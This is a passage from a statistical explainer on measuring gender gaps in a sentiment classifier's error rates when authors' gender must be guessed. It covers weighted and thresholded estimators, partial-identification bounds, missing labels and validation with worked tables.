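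men's estimated error rate = sum of (*p* × *E*) / sum of *p*

For women, 1 − *p* replaces *p*. In the example with explicit and indirect posts, each explicit post counts as 0.3 of a man's post and 0.7 of a woman's, and each indirect post counts as 0.7 of a man's and 0.3 of a woman's. The resulting estimates, 24% for men and 16% for women, equal the true rates.

The weighted estimator works here because women and men who write in the same style have the same error rate. If men have a higher error rate than women within a style, the estimator spreads their extra errors over both genders and understates the gap. Chen and colleagues express this with a covariance, which measures how far two things vary together:

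bias in men's estimated rate = −(average covariance between being a man and being misclassified, within each style) / (men's share of posts)

If men write a share *s* of the posts in one style and their error rate is *g* points higher than women's, the covariance for that style is *s*(1 − *s*)*g*. Women's estimated rate is biased in the opposite direction from men's. In the example, *s* is 0.3 or 0.7, and the two biases together change the measured gap by −0.84*g*.

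The table keeps the same mix of styles but changes the error rates. The second and fourth rows adapt two lending examples from Chen and colleagues, replacing neighbourhoods with styles and loan approvals with errors.

| Women's errors, explicit / indirect | Men's errors, explicit / indirect | True gap | Thresholded | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 30% | 10% / 30% | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
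| 10% / 30% | 14% / 34% | 12 | 21.6 | 8.6 |
| 30% / 80% | 20% / 70% | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| 16% / 16% | 24% / 24% | 8 | 3.2 | 1.3 |

In the fourth row, women have the higher error rate within each style, but men have the higher rate overall because more of them write indirectly. Both estimators exaggerate the gap. In the last row, style has no effect on the sentiment classifier's errors, so wrong guesses about gender are unrelated to those errors. Both estimators understate the gap, the weighted one by more.

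When the error rate is higher for men, the thresholded estimator is certain to overstate the gap if two conditions hold: posts in a style typical of men have more errors whichever gender wrote them, and women have more errors than men within each style. If both conditions are reversed, it understates the gap. If only one is reversed, as in the third row, the result depends on which effect is stronger. The first condition usually matters more when the cut-off is high.

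Chen and colleagues tested both estimators on about 17 million American mortgage applications with self-reported race, guessing race from the neighbourhood alone. The thresholded estimator overstated the difference in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while the weighted estimator understated it. The true difference need not lie between the two estimates, as the last two rows of the table show.

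Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 also made the exaggeration worse, and increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that a low cut-off is better, because its bias was smaller when two opposing biases happened to offset each other.

In theory, guessing gender from the text would give the right gap in one case, when each sad post is weighted by the exact probability, given its full text, that a man wrote it. This would work because a text-only classifier has the same error rate for women and men among sad posts with identical text. But no real tool supplies exact probabilities, and Chen and colleagues' analysis does not consider errors in the probabilities.

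### Why the data may not determine the gap

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) shows that choosing a different estimator does not solve the problem. A researcher who guesses gender typically combines two sources. One contains posts and the classifier's errors, and the other contains data on how gender relates to names or writing style, but neither records both gender and errors for the same people.

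In the example, the researcher knows that 30 of the 100 indirect posts are misclassified and that men wrote 70 of the 100, but not how many of the errors are on men's posts. That number could be anything from 0 to 30. For the 100 explicit posts, with 10 errors and 30 posts by men, it could be anything from 0 to 10. Men's posts could therefore account for anywhere from 0 to 40 of the 40 errors, and women's posts for the rest. Since men and women each wrote 100 posts, the gap between their error rates could be anything from −40 to 40 percentage points. Collecting more posts of the same kind would not narrow this range.

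Kallus and colleagues calculate such bounds by working out how many errors could fall on men's posts within each style or name. That number can't exceed either the number of errors or the number of men's posts in that group, and it can't be less than their sum minus the group's total number of posts. Adding up these limits over all styles or names gives the widest and narrowest gaps that fit the data.

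Better guesses make the bounds much narrower. Suppose a name tool sorts the posts into two groups of equal size, with error rates of 16% for "women" and 24% for "men":

| Wrong labels in each group | Possible true gap |
|---|---|
| 5% | −2 to 18 points |
| 2% | 4 to 12 points |

As long as the share of wrong labels is below both error rates, the bounds are the measured gap plus or minus twice that share. A researcher would therefore need fewer than 2.5% wrong labels to show that a measured gap of 5 points has the right direction. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* describes other recent work that uses the tool's error rate and the results for the guessed groups to calculate upper limits on differences in error rates.

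These examples assume that the researcher knows how many of the sad posts men wrote. If the second source covers only posts in general, that number is uncertain too, and the bounds widen. Kallus and colleagues give formulas for this case as well.

They tested the method on two datasets. In a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications, they used county, income or both to guess race. The bounds contained the true difference in approval rates each time, but were so wide that they also included zero.

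The second test, like the error gap for emotions, measured missed cases. An algorithm recommended a high or low dose of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, for 4,891 patients. Using genetic markers closely related to race, the researchers could establish that, among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm identified a smaller share of Asian patients than of other patients. They could not tell whether it did better for white or Black patients, even after adding information about other medicines.

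Only additional assumptions can turn wide bounds into a single number. If women and men with the same name or style have equal error rates, the weighted estimator gives the true gap. Kallus and colleagues consider this kind of assumption unrealistic in many applications. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) similarly points out that the weighted estimator must be biased if a decision still depends on race among people who are otherwise alike, which is the kind of discrimination an audit is meant to find.

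### Authors whom the tool can't label

A strict tool for guessing gender can leave out most authors. Thelwall's first-name rule, for example, left out about 70% of the TripAdvisor data. If names are unrelated to how explicitly people write, the rule's few wrong labels would have made the difference between women and men look slightly too small. Leaving out the 70% could have made the difference look either larger or smaller.

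Losing more women than men doesn't bias the gap by itself, because the researcher calculates each gender's error rate separately. The bias arises when the people who drop out differ from those of the same gender who remain. Reviewers who hide behind a pseudonym might write more frankly, for example. Suppose the classifier's error rates are as follows:

| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled authors (30%) | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
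| Unlabelled authors (70%) | 20% | 21% | 1 point |
| Everyone | 20% | 22.2% | 2.2 points |

The researcher would see only the first row and report a gap more than twice the true size. If pseudonymous men wrote less frankly than other men, the reported gap would be too small.

Without knowing anyone's gender, a researcher can partly check whether the reviews labelled by the name tool are representative. TripAdvisor reviews have star ratings whether or not they are labelled, so the researcher can compare the classifier's overall error rate on labelled and unlabelled reviews. If the rates are 22.5% and 30%, the labelled reviews are clearly unrepresentative. Equal rates would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the errors could still be split differently between women and men in the two groups.

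Without further assumptions, the bounds on the gap across all authors are very wide. If the unlabelled authors have an overall error rate of 22.5% and half of them are men, the true gap could be anywhere from −30 to 33 points, given the first row of the table.

Methods for handling wrong labels don't necessarily work for missing ones. *Fairness Risks for Group-conditionally Missing Demographics* (2024), which studies labels that are missing more often in some groups than in others, points out that some of the methods for wrong labels need a second dataset to estimate how the mistakes arise. Such a dataset is much harder to obtain when labels are missing.

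### Choosing and checking a source of gender

Recorded gender is preferable even if only a small share of authors provide it, because a large enough sample of them makes guessing unnecessary.

A researcher who has to guess gender should never infer it from the text being classified. Using the author's other posts is little better, because someone who writes indirectly in one post probably does so in others. Guessing from a first name is safer, provided that the people whose gender the tool gets wrong don't also write differently.

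*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) argues that guessed groups are valuable for assessing fairness despite their errors. A researcher using a tool that guesses gender from names can test this by asking a random subsample of authors for their gender, including some whom the tool could not label. The researcher can then compare the gap in that subsample using the gender authors reported with the gap using guessed gender, to see whether guessing has changed it substantially.

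The share of wrong labels can be estimated more precisely from the subsample than their effect can. Suppose the subsample includes 400 sad posts labelled "women", each by a different author, and 5% of the labels are wrong. The margin of error for that share is about 2 percentage points. But only 20 posts have a wrong label, so the margin of error for the classifier's error rate on those posts is about 18 points.

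The researcher should therefore report bounds based on a plausible range of error rates for mislabelled authors. In the example with a measured gap of 8 points and 5% wrong labels, the bounds were −2 to 18 points because they allowed for the extreme case in which the classifier is wrong about every mislabelled author in one group and none in the other. If its error rate on mislabelled authors is between 10% and 40% in both groups, the true gap is between 5 and 11 points. Sampling error widens this range, so each limit needs its own confidence interval.
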